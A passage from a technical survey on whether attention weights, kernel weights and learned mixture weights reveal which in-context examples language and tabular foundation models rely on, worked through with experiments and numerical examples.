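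An attention head adds up value vectors, but its weights depend on everything in the prompt, so it was not obvious that a sum would fit well when Wang and colleagues used the same *w* for a whole batch of prompts. Part of the good fit, though, comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When they rebuilt each function vector from the parts of a different prompt, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80 to 0.85. The individual weights are also harder to determine when the parts are this similar, because moving some weight from one part to another changes the sum only slightly.

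In the full model, the representation of example 5 already includes information from earlier examples when the researchers isolate its contribution. The fifth weight therefore applies to everything that reaches the last position through example 5, including anything that came from examples 1 to 4.

For prompts with five country-to-capital examples, the fitted weights were 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.31 when the researchers blocked attention between examples. In the full model, they were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. Letting the examples attend to one another moved the largest weight from the fifth position to the second.

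The weight of 0.36 describes the second position across many prompts, each with different countries. The second example might contribute much more than this in one prompt and hardly anything in another, so the 0.36 isn't evidence that the model relied on example 2 for any particular answer.

### Recency and ambiguity

Wang and colleagues looked at the attention weights of the function-vector heads. When they blocked attention between examples, position explained most of the pattern on ordinary tasks, with later examples getting more weight. Allowing this attention largely evened out the weights in longer prompts. With ten country-to-capital examples, the average position of the heads' attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that perfectly even attention would give. On such a task, the heads' average weights hardly differ from one example to another.

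The pattern changed when the researchers used five tasks in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, such as English-to-French translation with pairs like "menu: menu". Even when they blocked attention between examples, the heads tended to attend more to the unambiguous ones. The key vectors caused this preference. When the researchers gave the ambiguous examples key vectors from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and position was again the main influence. The reverse swap had a similar effect.

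Contextualization made the preference for unambiguous examples much stronger. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention that went to examples when attention between examples was blocked, close to the 30% an even split would give. In the full model, they received 61%. The fitted weights changed similarly. In prompts with five examples, where the second and fourth were unambiguous, the weight of the ambiguous fifth example fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

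This is one of the better cases for reading attention, because the heads gave the most weight to the examples that determine the task. But seeing this required a controlled setting, with known function-vector heads and averages over 100 prompts. The weights also depend on the other examples in the prompt. The same example, "make: made", may get a large weight among ambiguous verbs and an ordinary one among other unambiguous verbs.

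### Swapping attention and content

Contextualization could improve a function vector by changing how much attention each example gets, which depends on the query and key vectors, or by changing what the model takes from each example, which depends on the value vectors. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the full model and a version with attention between examples blocked. They then combined query and key vectors from either run with value vectors from either run, which gave four combinations.

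For each combination, they measured the function vector's quality, again as accuracy on prompts without examples. They then used Shapley values to divide the gain from contextualization between the query and key vectors on one side and the value vectors on the other.

The experiment covered six Gemma and Llama models with 3, 5 or 10 examples. On ambiguous tasks, the query and key vectors contributed at least 5 points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, prompt length and arrangement, and the value vectors did so in 56. Only three combinations had a gain of that size from the value vectors alone. On ordinary tasks, neither contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations, so contextualization often made little difference.

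This helps to interpret the earlier fall from 90% to 46%. Bakalova and colleagues had replaced key and value vectors together, so either could have caused the fall. The later result suggests that much of it came from the keys, and that ambiguous examples mainly change how much attention the others receive. If so, the attention weights of these heads capture an important part of how examples affect one another, but they wouldn't show which earlier example caused a weight to rise. Also, how well a function vector works on a new query doesn't directly measure the model's answer to the original one, since later layers still have to use the vector.

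Wang and colleagues also replaced either the examples or the query in the run that supplied the last position's query vector. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples shifted attention toward the ambiguous examples, while replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to examples. Capitalization was the exception, because the query had more influence than the examples on how the heads divided their attention among the examples. All these tasks have short answers and a simple rule, and the researchers leave longer reasoning to future work.

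### Which part of the example?

Even if we knew exactly how much example 5 mattered, we would not know what the model used from it. The model could have used the input, the label, a rule suggested by their pairing, or the layout, which shows what an answer should look like.

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the correct pairing of inputs and outputs matters by giving the last position information from mismatched pairs, such as "France: London". The model failed on four of the five tasks but kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the person-to-sport task. It probably knows which sport a famous athlete plays, so it only has to recognize that the prompt lists people and sports.

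This fits the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues found in language models from 2022 and earlier, a loss of 0 to 5 percentage points on average. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences did more harm, lowering performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Prompts with only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. Random labels had a larger effect in some cases, such as a financial news dataset on which GPT-J lost nearly 14 points.

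Random labels are a fairly mild test because, unlike flipped labels, they don't follow an alternative rule that the model could learn. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, and someone swaps the "positive" and "negative" labels on all the examples in its prompt. Its accuracy will stay near 90% if it ignores how reviews and labels are paired, drop toward 50% if the labels only confuse it, and could fall to 10% if it learns the flipped rule.

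*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that larger models are better at following flipped labels. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it, so they stopped using the labels' usual meanings but did not adopt the flipped ones. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions had weakened the ability to follow flipped labels, and further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Small models still have trouble in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where their answers matched the flipped labels only 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, barely above chance.

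A model can depend heavily on how inputs and answers are paired in the examples when nothing else reveals the task. In *Watch and Learn* (October 2026), Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a few images with answers and a general instruction that didn't state the rule. With four examples, it got 66.6% right. Shuffling the answers among the examples lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, and removing the examples lowered it by 34.2, so about nine tenths of the benefit came from having the right answer next to the right image. With two examples, the share was about three quarters.

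The contrast with the 2022 result probably has as much to do with the tasks as with the models. A language model can label a review using the meaning of "positive" it learned in training, but the hidden rule of a visual puzzle has to come from the prompt. On two of the puzzle tasks, accuracy was 78.3% when the instruction described the task and 44.8% when it didn't. Shabtay and colleagues also trained the model on puzzles whose rule appeared only in the examples. Its accuracy with four examples rose to 88.6%, and shuffling the answers then lowered it by 52.3 points. When the training prompts also stated the rule, shuffling lowered accuracy by 42.8 points.

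Other recent models make little use of how inputs and labels are paired. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels on the example sound clips given to two audio models. The models followed the required answer format as well as before, and the paper concludes that they use examples mostly to learn the format and the set of possible labels. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), some vision-language models did about equally well with shuffled and correct examples, and often just repeated the last example's label. After a single example, Qwen2-VL-2B gave that example's label 83% of the time on one image-classification test, and its accuracy dropped to 43%.

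The inputs can matter even when every label is correct. In the film-review experiment by Qiu and colleagues, replacing all 32 examples with edited versions ("I can't say…") lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 100% to 56.9% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.9% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sunrise, lowered accuracy much less, to 85.6% and 95.1%, although a label like "positive" makes no sense for such a sentence. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100% in both tests. The smaller models may have picked up the negation in the edited reviews and applied it to ordinary ones.

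The position of the edited reviews also mattered, though its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited ones came last (58.1%, compared with 72.9% for random positions). Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first.

One number per example can't show which part of the example affected the answer. Suppose that deleting example 3 lowers the probability of the answer by 0.4. If the model tends to repeat the latest label, the effect may come from the label alone, regardless of the input. In a visual puzzle it may come from the pairing of input and output, and in the edited reviews from the wording of the input. If the prompt has no other examples, the model may have needed example 3 only for the format. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to keep the example in place and change one part at a time. "The model relied on example 3" is too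 vague a description of the result, because the model may have used only the label.

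## Models that predict by an explicit weighted average of example labels

In a language model, many layers separate an attention weight from the answer, and information from different examples mixes in those layers. Engineers can make the connection more direct by making the model's last step a weighted average of the examples' labels. Each weight then sets how much its example's label counts in that average, so if weights show reliance in any model, they should in this kind.

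Miftachov and colleagues built such a model, KernelICL, from TabICL, a family of tabular foundation models. TabICL turns each row of a table into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the row. A small neural network then turns the query's embedding into a prediction. KernelICL drops that network and compares the query's embedding with each example's:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x),\,h(x_i))}{\sum_j K(h(x),\,h(x_j))}$$

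Here *h(x)* is the embedding of the query, *h* of *x* with a subscript is the embedding of an example, and the kernel *K* measures how similar they are. With labels of 0 and 1, *ŷ* is the predicted probability of class 1. This is kernel regression, which Han and colleagues proposed as a rough description of language models and which KernelICL computes exactly in its last step.

### Three kernels and one set of embeddings

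Miftachov and colleagues tried three kernels. Standard attention uses the dot-product kernel, exp(*γ q · k*), which measures how well the embeddings *q* and *k* align. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−*γ*‖*q* − *k*‖²), depends only on the distance between them. The nearest-neighbour kernel gives equal weight to a fixed number of the closest examples and no weight to the rest.

Suppose three examples with labels 1, 0 and 1 lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the query. With *γ* = 0.5, the Gaussian kernel gives them weights of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the prediction is 0.82. With *γ* = 0.1, the weights are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21, and the prediction is 0.66. Averaging the two nearest examples gives 0.5. The embeddings are the same each time, so the weights depend partly on a setting, which the researchers chose for each dataset by testing several values on held-out parts of the labelled rows.

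Distances between examples and queries mean little unless both are embedded in the same way. TabICL normally treats them differently, so a labelled row and an unlabelled row with identical inputs get different embeddings. KernelICL therefore runs every example through TabICL's last stage a second time, as if it were a query, and uses the resulting embeddings. A query with the same inputs as an example then gets the same embedding. For very large tables, this nearly doubles the time needed to compute the embeddings.

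An earlier model, SoftKNN-ICL, has no such shared embeddings. Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025) describe it in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*. It is a 12-layer transformer trained on 24.6 million synthetic tables to predict with an attention-weighted average of the example labels. They tested it on 30 datasets of at most 2,000 rows and measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. SoftKNN-ICL averaged 0.880, compared with 0.882 for an ordinary model trained on the same kind of synthetic data and 0.886 for the first version of TabPFN.

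KernelICL also loses very little accuracy. Miftachov and colleagues tested it on 55 two-class datasets on subjects such as bankruptcy, software defects and diabetes. They compared it with a copy of TabICL that had the same extra training but kept a small neural network, or opaque head, as its last step.

| Last step | Accuracy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque head | 82.91% | no weights |
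| Dot-product kernel | 82.88% | 28.81% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| Nearest neighbours, number chosen for each dataset | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The first four accuracies don't differ significantly. The original TabICL scored 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged its predictions over 32 differently prepared copies of each table. Koshil and colleagues avoided such averaging because it would make their model's predictions harder to understand.

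### Perplexity

The right-hand column measures how widely the weights are spread. A person can check five examples but not five thousand, so Miftachov and colleagues calculate the perplexity of the weights:

$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Bigr)$$

If five examples each have a weight of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. In the case with three examples, it is 1.7 for the concentrated weights and 2.9 for the more even ones. Perplexity therefore gives an effective number of examples to inspect. Relative perplexity is perplexity divided by the number of examples in the table.

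For a table with 1,000 examples, the Gaussian kernel's average of 28.63% would mean an effective number of 286, and even the nearest-neighbour version's 11.89% would mean 119. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many to inspect, and they suggest that users narrow the weights and accept some loss of accuracy. With five neighbours, the loss was about 1.5 percentage points. At similar levels of sparsity, KernelICL was about 5 points more accurate than ordinary nearest neighbours, which measure distance on the raw columns.

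A low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a few examples hold most of the weight. Suppose one example has a weight of 0.5 and 100 others have 0.005 each. The perplexity is exactly 20, but the top 20 examples hold only about 60% of the weight.

Accuracy also doesn't determine how concentrated the weights should be, because models with very different weights can be almost equally accurate. The dot-product version had a relative perplexity of 28.81% when it compared embeddings of 512 numbers and 60.12% when it compared embeddings of 16 numbers, but its accuracy fell only from 82.88% to 82.79%.

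### What removing an example does to the average

The weighted average makes it possible to calculate the effect of removing an example, at least if the embeddings stay the same. When example *i* leaves, its contribution *w y* disappears from the sum, and the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*) so that they add up to 1 again. The new prediction is

$$\hat{y}_{\setminus i} = \frac{\hat{y} - w_i y_i}{1 - w_i}$$

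Subtracting the old prediction gives the change:

$$\hat{y}_{\setminus i} - \hat{y} = \frac{w_i\,(\hat{y} - y_i)}{1 - w_i}$$

The effect depends on the weight and also on how far the example's label is from the prediction. Suppose a table has six examples and the model predicts 0.9:

| Example | Weight | Label | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | +0.10 |
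| C, D, E and F (each) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.01 |

A has five times the weight of B, but removing either one moves the prediction by the same amount. C has the same weight as B, but removing it moves the prediction only a ninth as far. B is the only example with a different label, so removing it leaves examples that all have the same label, whereas removing C barely changes the weighted average.

If two examples have equal weights and opposite labels, removing the one labeled 0 changes the prediction *ŷ*/(1 − *ŷ*) times as much as removing the one labeled 1. This ratio is 9 for a prediction of 0.9 and 99 for a prediction of 0.99. So when a model is confident, the examples that individually matter most tend to be the ones that disagree with its prediction, whereas a list sorted by weight will usually start with examples that agree. If every example with any weight has the same label, removing any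 one of them doesn't change the prediction.

Among examples with the same label, a larger weight always means a larger effect, because *w*/(1 − *w*) grows with *w*. But ranking examples with different labels by weight can put them in the wrong order.

When the model predicts a quantity, even this rule fails. Suppose it predicts a house price of $300,000. Removing an example with a weight of 0.5 and a price of $300,000 would not change the prediction, but removing one with a weight of 0.05 and a price of $680,000 would lower it by $20,000.

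Changing an example's label in the final sum, with all the weights held fixed, changes the prediction by exactly the example's weight times the change in the label. Switching A's label from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 0.5, and switching B's from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.1. So an example's weight measures reliance on its label in the last step, while the formula above measures reliance on its presence in that step.

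Because of the redundancy problem, removing a group of examples can change the prediction by much more than the sum of their separate effects, even in this simple average. A group's effect follows the same formula, with the group's total weight in place of *w* and its weighted average label in place of *y*. Removing A, C, D, E and F together leaves only B, and the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0, while their separate effects add up to only −0.14.

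Koshil and colleagues came close to testing groups of examples when they kept only the highest-weighted ones in SoftKNN-ICL's average. The AUC fell from 0.880 to 0.861 with the top ten, 0.846 with the top five, and 0.775 with only the top one, so the many examples with small weights mattered as a group. In simple two-dimensional tests, the model used only a few examples when the nearest ones clearly pointed to one class, and spread its weights more widely when the labels nearby were mixed.

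The nearest-neighbour kernel needs a different calculation, because when one neighbour is removed, the next closest example takes its place. The effect of the removal therefore depends on an example that had no weight in the original prediction. Suppose four of the five neighbours have label 1, so the prediction is 0.8. Removing one of those four leaves the prediction at 0.8 if its replacement also has label 1, but lowers it to 0.6 if the replacement has label 0.

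### Embeddings that depend on the whole table

All these calculations hold the embeddings fixed, but deleting a row and rerunning KernelICL would change the other rows' embeddings. TabICL first computes statistics for each column from the labelled rows, and later uses the examples and their labels to compute every row's embedding. The embedding of example 5 therefore depends on examples 1 to 4, much as it does in the language models of the previous section, but in a table it also depends on the later examples.

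In the case with six examples, removing A while keeping the embeddings fixed gives the other five a weight of 0.2 each and a prediction of 0.8. Suppose that removing A also changes how the model embeds the rows, and B's weight rises to 0.4. The prediction is then 0.6, so the real effect of removing A is −0.3, three times what the formula gives. A shift in the other direction could cancel the effect or reverse it. The same problem arises when a label in the table changes, because the labels help to determine the embeddings.

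Miftachov and colleagues checked whether KernelICL measures similarity sensibly. In one test, they added 18 columns of random noise to simple datasets with two useful columns. Ordinary kernel methods got much worse, but KernelICL still separated the classes well. They never deleted a row, reran the model and compared the change with the row's weight or with the formula.

Another test compared the five nearest neighbours chosen by KernelICL and by ordinary nearest neighbours for 154 people in a diabetes dataset. KernelICL's neighbours were 61% closer to the query in blood glucose and 35% closer in body mass index, relative to each method's average distance, but further away in insulin and skin thickness. Doctors regard glucose and body mass index as the main risk factors, and KernelICL was also more accurate (75.3% against 68.8%). These results make its choice of neighbours plausible and suggest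 that the embeddings contain useful information, but they don't show whether removing a given neighbour would change the prediction.

A later version, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), replaces "Interpretable" in the title with "Inspectable" and claims only "prediction-layer inspectability", which fits the evidence better. The main text still has no removal test, but it adds the case of a 67-year-old with a glucose level of 194, whom the model wrongly classified as diabetic. The three neighbours shown were all diabetic, with glucose levels of 190, 197 and 195. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin suggest that a doctor could notice that these patients are much younger and overrule the model, but the first is 66, and only the other two, aged 39 and 55, are much younger.

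The paper presents these neighbours as the cases driving the decision. But if the model used only those three and the embeddings stayed fixed, no single neighbour was necessary for the classification. Removing one would bring in a fourth patient, and even if that patient didn't have diabetes, two of the three votes would still be for diabetes. The list is still useful to the doctor, who wants to know what kind of patient the model treats as similar.

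Koshil and colleagues describe a related limitation of SoftKNN-ICL. It combines labels transparently, but it remains unclear why the transformer selects those particular examples.

### The layer-9 vote in TabPFNv2

Some models may act like a weighted vote even though they weren't designed to. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three models on 49 classification datasets. One of the models was TabPFNv2, the 2025 version of TabPFN, which, unlike the newest versions, doesn't end with a weighted average of labels.

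In TabPFNv2, the rule that best matched the model's predictions was a vote weighted by attention at layer 9 of 12, counting from zero. For each query, the researchers averaged the attention weights on the examples over the layer's six heads, then added up the weights for each class. The resulting shares had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities. The correlation was higher with two classes (0.93) than with ten (0.80).

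The vote got 80.4% of the answers right, compared with 85.4% for TabPFNv2 itself. Biloš and colleagues had set conditions for calling a rule faithful, including a limit of 3 percentage points on this gap. They treat a gap of 4.5 points as evidence against the same rule in another model, Mitra, but TabPFNv2's average gap is larger, at 5.0 points. However, they report that TabPFNv2 met their conditions on 40 of the 49 datasets.

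A high correlation isn't always informative about the individual weights. As a check, the researchers calculated correlations after shuffling the rows 1,000 times. On most of the datasets they list, the real correlation was far above the shuffled ones. On a dataset about bank customers, it was 0.976 but only about 1.5 standard deviations above them. Perhaps one class was so common there that almost any weights would have produced a similar vote.

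The choice of head matters too. On a diabetes dataset, the votes of three heads had correlations of about 0.97 with the model's predictions, but another head's vote had a correlation of −0.40. Someone who picked that head would see weights that tend to favour the wrong class. The best layer can also change with training. Two released versions of Mitra have the same architecture, but the vote works best at layer 9 in one and at layer 12 in the other.

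### Flattening the attention

Biloš and colleagues then gave every example the same attention weight at layer 9 and let the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. TabPFNv2 therefore needs uneven attention at this layer. This is stronger evidence than Han and colleagues had for GPT-J, where nobody had disabled the heads.

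But flattening changes all the weights at once, so it can't show whether any one of them is right. Many sets of weights give each class the same total, as with the votes in GPT-J, and flattening changes those totals too. A more specific test would shuffle the weights only among examples with the same label. If the predictions stayed the same, they would depend only on the totals.

Besides the vote, the model relies on a feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every position separately after attention has gathered information. Disabling these networks lowered accuracy to 0.42 on a panel of ten datasets. Biloš and colleagues describe the attention at layer 9 as necessary but not sufficient.

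Flattening the attention does less damage when the model predicts quantities, lowering the average *R*² from 0.79 to 0.59. The attention was already more even in this setting, so flattening changed it less. The largest weight averaged at most about 0.26, compared with 0.93 for classification.

Such sharp attention does not always indicate importance. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found two heads in the first layer of TabPFN-2.5 with equally concentrated attention on a simple arithmetic task. Disabling one had by far the largest effect of any head in the model, while disabling the other had almost none. These heads combine information across columns, however, not across examples.

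In TabPFNv2, distance between the raw rows explained a median of 17% of the variation in the layer-9 weights, while distance between the rows' representations one layer earlier explained 49%. So the examples with the most weight aren't simply those that look most like the query. The representations come from nine layers of processing in which the examples could influence one another. As in KernelICL, deleting an example would change these representations and could change the remaining weights.

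### Whole classes in TabICLv2

The same kind of vote fails in TabICLv2, a newer relative of the model behind KernelICL. The vote was right 47.0% of the time, no better than guessing the most common class, while the model itself was right 86.4% of the time. In two earlier TabICL versions the vote reached 59.0% and 62.6%, far below the models' own accuracy. TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2 are about equally accurate on these datasets, but a person who learned to read attention in TabPFNv2 would be misled by it in TabICLv2.

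Biloš and colleagues used a different rule there, averaging the final representations of all the examples in each class and assigning each query to the class with the nearest average. This gave the right answer 85.4% of the time. No single layer's attention seemed essential. Flattening attention in the first layer of the model's main stage lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and flattening it in the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Flattening it in all twelve layers lowered accuracy by 29 points.

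If TabICLv2 behaves like this rule, it makes little sense to claim that it relies on examples 3 and 7 in particular. Removing one of a class's *n* examples moves the class average by 1/(*n* − 1) of the example's distance from that average. In a class of 400 examples, this fraction is about 0.25%, so almost no single example would matter unless the query lay very close to the boundary between two classes. Removing an example could still have a larger effect by changing the representations.

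Biloš and colleagues write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". They describe the rules as simple, testable accounts of how the models behave, which can also predict where a model will fail. For example, a vote should be vulnerable to "hub poisoning", in which someone flips the labels of the most central examples in the table.

The researchers flipped the labels of the most central 15% of examples in 24 datasets. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points in TabPFNv2, 3.3 in TabICLv2 and 2.8 in Mitra. The margins of error overlap widely, so the attack hurt models with different prediction rules about equally. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lost more accuracy than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered tables, but Mitra, which also fits the voting rule, did not. These results only weakly support the idea that voting causes the vulnerability.

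The test is also weak evidence about the attention weights. According to the paper's list of settings, the researchers chose the hubs by how similar their representations were to those of other examples, although the paper describes the hubs as the most-attended points. A more direct test would flip the labels of the examples with the highest attention weights and compare the damage with that from flipping the same number of low-weight examples.

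The results for TabICLv2 may also apply to KernelICL, which starts from a model of the same family. Biloš and colleagues tried predicting from the examples whose final representations in TabICLv2 were closest to the query's. The single nearest example gave the right label 85.5% of the time, and a vote among the nearest ten gave it 85.8% of the time. By that stage, examples of the same class seem to be almost interchangeable. The query's representation may already largely determine its class, with the nearest examples mostly supplying the name of that class. KernelICL's extra training could have changed this. If it didn't, its weights correctly show which labels the last step averaged, but many other examples of the same class would have given the same answer.

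## Weights trained to improve accuracy

The model itself computes the attention weights and label weights described in the earlier sections. Weights set by a person or a training procedure reflect what improved accuracy, which may differ from how much the unmodified model used each example.

### Scaling an example's keys or attention

In *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, Yang, Dai and colleagues kept all the examples in one prompt and gave each a weight *w* that changes how much attention it gets. They tried two ways of applying it. One multiplies the example's key vectors by *w* before the softmax. The other multiplies the example's attention weight *a* afterwards and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

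$$s_i' = \frac{q \cdot (w_i k_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{w_i a_i}{\sum_j w_j a_j}$$

If two examples have equal attention and the first gets a weight of 1.2, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Scaling the keys is less predictable, because a weight above 1 can lower the attention to some of an example's tokens. A weight of 1.1 turns a scaled dot product of 2 into 2.2, which increases the token's attention relative to the unscaled tokens, but it turns −2 into −2.2, which reduces it.

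To choose weights without extra labelled data, Yang and colleagues hid the label of one example, gave the model that example's input as the query, and recorded the probability it assigned to the hidden label. They repeated this for every example and preferred weights with a high average log-probability. For the keys, each weight could be 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. Eight examples allow 6,561 combinations, but setting the weights one example at a time takes 24 trials.

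The experiments covered five GPT-style models and eight text-classification tasks. With eight examples per prompt, scaling the keys raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 65.9% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 72.8% to 75.1% in one with 13 billion. Scaling the attention after it was computed, instead of the keys, gave smaller gains, to 61.4% and 73.7%.

The examples with the highest weights were not the ones that worked best alone. On film reviews, examples with a weight of 1.1 gave an average accuracy of 58.3% when each was the only example in the prompt, compared with 65.2% for a weight of 1.0 and 61.4% for 0.9. Weights were also higher at the start of the prompt and lower in the middle. Perhaps they partly correct biases in how the model uses examples. If the unmodified model underuses the first examples, the search will raise their weights, and a large weight would then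 indicate underuse.

### Mixing the outputs of separate groups

Khalifa and colleagues combined the outputs of their separate groups of examples in several ways. If *p* with the subscript *i* is the probability that group *i* gives to an answer *y*, the final probability can be a weighted product or a weighted sum:

$$P_{\text{product}}(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}, \qquad P_{\text{sum}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$$

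The doubling examples from earlier show the difference between the sum and the product. For the query 7, the model splits its probability evenly between 14 and 10 when it sees only "3: 6", and between 14 and 12 when it sees only "5: 10". With weights of 0.5 each, the sum gives 14 a probability of 0.5, and 10 and 12 get 0.25 each. The product gives 14 nearly all the probability, because 10 and 12 each get almost no probability from one of the examples.

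Khalifa and colleagues weighted each group by the average similarity between its examples and the query, without training the weights. They tried a third rule, which takes the largest weighted probability from any group. On 12 tasks with GPT-J, this rule beat a single prompt by an average of 2.4 points with six examples and 1.9 with ten. Its lead over a single prompt with the most similar examples placed last was only 1.2 and 0.75 points, respectively, so much of the gain may come from using similarity at all.

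Later work found that how examples are grouped can greatly affect accuracy. *Submodular Context Partitioning and Compression for In-Context Learning* (2025) divided 40 examples into groups in several ways, and one of these ways raised the product rule's accuracy by 29.2 points on TREC, a dataset of questions to classify by type. A group's weight applies to that particular combination of examples and can't simply be divided among them.

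### Learning the weights

Hong, van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of In-Context Learners*, learned the weights from labelled queries. They used the product rule, written with logarithms:

$$P(y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \log p_i(y)\Bigr)$$

Here each *w* can be any number, including a negative one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answers and leaves the language model's parameters alone. The following accuracies are for Llama 3 8B with 30 examples, either in one prompt or in 30 groups of one:

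| Task | One prompt | Groups, equal weights | Groups, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 76.4% | 73.4% | 81.3% |
| Hateful tweets | 53.5% | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 78.1% | 65.3% | 79.5% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 86.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

With the best number of groups for each task, learned weights beat the single prompt on five of seven datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights, because the training queries contain information that the 30 examples don't. However, on the two tweet tasks, learned weights were already ahead when both approaches had only about 20 labelled examples in total.

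*Divide, Reweight, and Conquer* (2024) proposes a similar method that finds the weights without gradients. Hong and colleagues adapted it to their tests, and the adapted version scored below their 30 learned weights on all seven datasets. They also trained a small network to calculate weights for examples it had never seen. Its weights beat equal weights on every dataset, although they reached only 77.3% on offensive tweets.

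### What a mixing weight measures

A weight in such a mixture is a true coefficient on a group's output. With two possible labels, let *ℓ* be the log-odds a group gives to "positive", which is its probability on the logit scale. The mixture's log-odds for a query *x* are

$$\ell(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(x)$$

Removing group *i* from the mixture while keeping the other weights fixed changes the result by exactly −*w ℓ*, because the model runs each group separately and the other groups' outputs stay the same. Calculating the mixture's reliance on a group therefore doesn't require running the model again. In KernelICL, by contrast, deleting a row from the table changes the other rows' embeddings.

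How much the model relies on a group of examples for a given answer depends on both the group's weight and its output. Suppose group A has a weight of 0.9 and group B has a weight of 0.1. If A gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.9, A contributes nothing to the answer, while B contributes 0.22 and decides it alone. The learned weights are the same for every query, so they can't show how each group's contribution changes with its output.

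These weights are even weaker evidence of which examples the ordinary model relies on when all the examples are in one prompt. There, information can pass from one example to another, which mattered greatly for some tasks in Gemma-2 2B. Putting each example in its own group prevents this. On paraphrases, 30 separate runs with equal weights did almost 13 points worse than one prompt, so the two procedures clearly differ.

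In another experiment, Hong and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B factual questions with 12 worked examples and replaced the answers in some of the examples with "yes", "no", "foo" or "bar". With ten corrupted examples, the average learned weight was 0.64 for the two intact ones and −0.03 for the corrupted ones, and the mixture largely kept its accuracy. When the ordinary model received the same examples in one prompt, its accuracy fell sharply as the number of corrupted ones grew. It relied heavily on examples that the mixture almost ignored. The learned weights were good at identifying bad examples, but they were misleading as a description of which examples the ordinary model relied on.

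### Weights that the data can't determine

If two groups give identical outputs for every query, no amount of training data can determine how to divide the weight between them:

$$p(y)^{0.5}\,p(y)^{0.5} = p(y)^{0.9}\,p(y)^{0.1} = p(y)$$

In the weighted sum, too, only the total of the two weights affects the predictions. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions as 0.9 and 0.1, so one person could report that the groups count equally and another that the first counts nine times as much. If negative weights are allowed, 1.5 and −0.5 also give the same predictions. Many training procedures penalize large weights, which would favour 0.5 and 0.5, but that preference comes from the penalty, not the examples.

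This can happen even if no two groups are identical. If the log-odds from group C are always the average of those from A and B, then giving A and B a weight of 0.5 each has the same effect as giving C a weight of 1 and the others nothing. With 30 groups, such combinations can arise in many ways, at least approximately. A slightly different set of training queries could then change the weights a lot and the accuracy hardly at all. Hong and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, but they drew new examples each time, so the spread in their results doesn't show how stable the weights are for a fixed set of examples.

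The overall size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Doubling every weight in the product rule gives the top answer a higher probability but never changes which answer ranks first. Doubling every weight in Yang and colleagues' scaled-attention formula has no effect.

Hong and colleagues also used the weights to select examples. They trained a mixture of 90 offensive-tweet examples, which reached 83.4% accuracy, and then kept only the 30 with the highest weights. Accuracy dropped to 74.3%, whereas 30 random examples with weights trained for that set reached 81.3%. The 90 weights were useful as a set, and a high weight did not show that an example was valuable without the others.

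### Negative weights

A negative weight means that when a group favours an answer, the mixture counts this against the answer. The examples in such a group are sometimes wrong or useless. For example, when half of the 30 examples for the offensive-tweet task were film reviews with sentiment labels, the average weight was −0.006 for the reviews and 0.011 for the tweets.

But a group can have a negative weight because it is useful. In the following made-up case, both groups lean towards "offensive" by 2 on the log-odds scale, and only group A responds to the tweet:

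| | Offensive tweet | Harmless tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "offensive" from group A | 3 | 1 |
| Log-odds of "offensive" from group B | 2 | 2 |
| Mixture with weights 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |

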